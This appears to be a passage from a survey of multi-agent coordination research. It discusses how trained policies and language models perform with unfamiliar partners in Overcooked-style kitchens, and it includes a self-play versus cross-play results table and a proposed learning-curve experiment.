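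A team needs ten units of wood and five of stone to build a shelter. The agents must bring them to a construction site, and then either build in the same tick or complete a handover. An untrained network acts almost at random and will hardly ever do all this, so training has almost nothing to reinforce, as with turning in Clean Up.

Tessera and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining gives stronger language models a limited advantage in construction. The advantage is small in absolute terms. The prompt may be just as important as pretraining, since it lists the materials for each structure and describes how to build, while the trained agents receive no such instructions. Removing the recipes from the prompt and measuring construction again would help separate the two explanations.

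### Trained policies with unfamiliar partners

ALEM's trained agents played with the teammates they had trained with. A trained policy can do much worse with an unfamiliar partner, even in the environment it was trained in. *OvercookedV2* measures this drop in the five original Overcooked-AI kitchens.

For each kitchen, the researchers trained ten networks separately with PPO. Each network played only with itself during training. The researchers then compared each network's score when paired with itself (self-play) to its score when paired with networks from the other training runs (cross-play).

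They suspected that many networks failed in cross-play simply because they reached unfamiliar situations. A partner might take a different route or arrive a few ticks later, leaving the kitchen in a state the network had never seen. To test this, they let all the networks play with each other, saved every tenth state of the game and started further training episodes from these states. They repeated this ten times without increasing the total number of training ticks. Each network still trained only with itself, so it could not learn the others' habits directly.

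| Kitchen | Normal training: self-play | Normal training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

After normal training, the networks lost more than half their score in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit when paired with unfamiliar partners. Training from varied starts removed nearly all of the loss in Forced Coordination. The gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 104 points to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. The paper attributes most of the original problem to poor coverage of possible states. This explanation fits Forced Coordination best, since a sizeable gap remains in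 the other two kitchens.

A small guessing game in the same paper illustrates the explanation. Alice knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light one of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which one lights up. Whichever button Alice presses, Bob can identify the pet from whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even.

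Bobs who trained with one Alice failed with others solely because they had practised only with the buttons she usually pressed. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner, so the task required no agreement between the players, and the learning method was good enough to solve it.

Cross-play can also miss failures that appear with people. In Cramped Room, the networks' scores barely dropped when they played with each other. In the same kitchen, as described earlier, trained agents stalled when a human partner left plates on several counters. Those agents were different networks, trained by Carroll and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But ten networks trained in the same way may all keep the counters clear. If so, neither their games nor starting states collected from those games would include plates left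 on several counters.

### Lack of practice or lack of ability

A policy may score low with an unfamiliar partner because it could have learned the right response but never had the chance, or because it cannot produce that response however long it trains. Results with varied starts support the first explanation for much of the loss in the original kitchens.

The second is more plausible when partners have to settle on a convention during play. *OvercookedV2* adds kitchens of this kind, where agents have to combine different pieces of information and no fixed way of playing suits every partner. Broader training did not solve these kitchens, and the tested methods struggled most when agents had to adapt during the episode.

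Language models don't always outperform trained policies when paired with unfamiliar partners. In Goel and colleagues' tests, ProAgent always scored below at least one trained agent. A policy trained for variety can therefore be a much stronger baseline than one trained only with itself, and a study that compares language models only with self-play policies may exaggerate their advantage.

The same two explanations apply when a language model scores below a trained policy. Lack of practice clearly matters in some games, since training taught Qwen3-4B to choose well from a menu in Overcooked-AI and to act in time in real-time games.

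None of ALEM's language models had practiced the game, so practice cannot explain the differences between them. They all used the same scaffold, yet Gemini's coordination score on Hard was two and a half times the average. The difference must lie in the models themselves, though some may have learned more about similar games during pretraining. Most of the models therefore lack some ability that Gemini has at least in part.

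A single score after a billion ticks cannot separate the effects of practice and ability, but learning curves would reveal more. Researchers could train a small network and a language model in the same kitchen, with the same menu, planner and observations, and regularly test both with partners neither had trained with. Before training, the network would choose almost at random, while the language model could already use its general knowledge and the written rules. If the gap closed with training, the weaker player had mainly lacked practice. If it remained after both curves levelled off, a difference in ability would be more likely.
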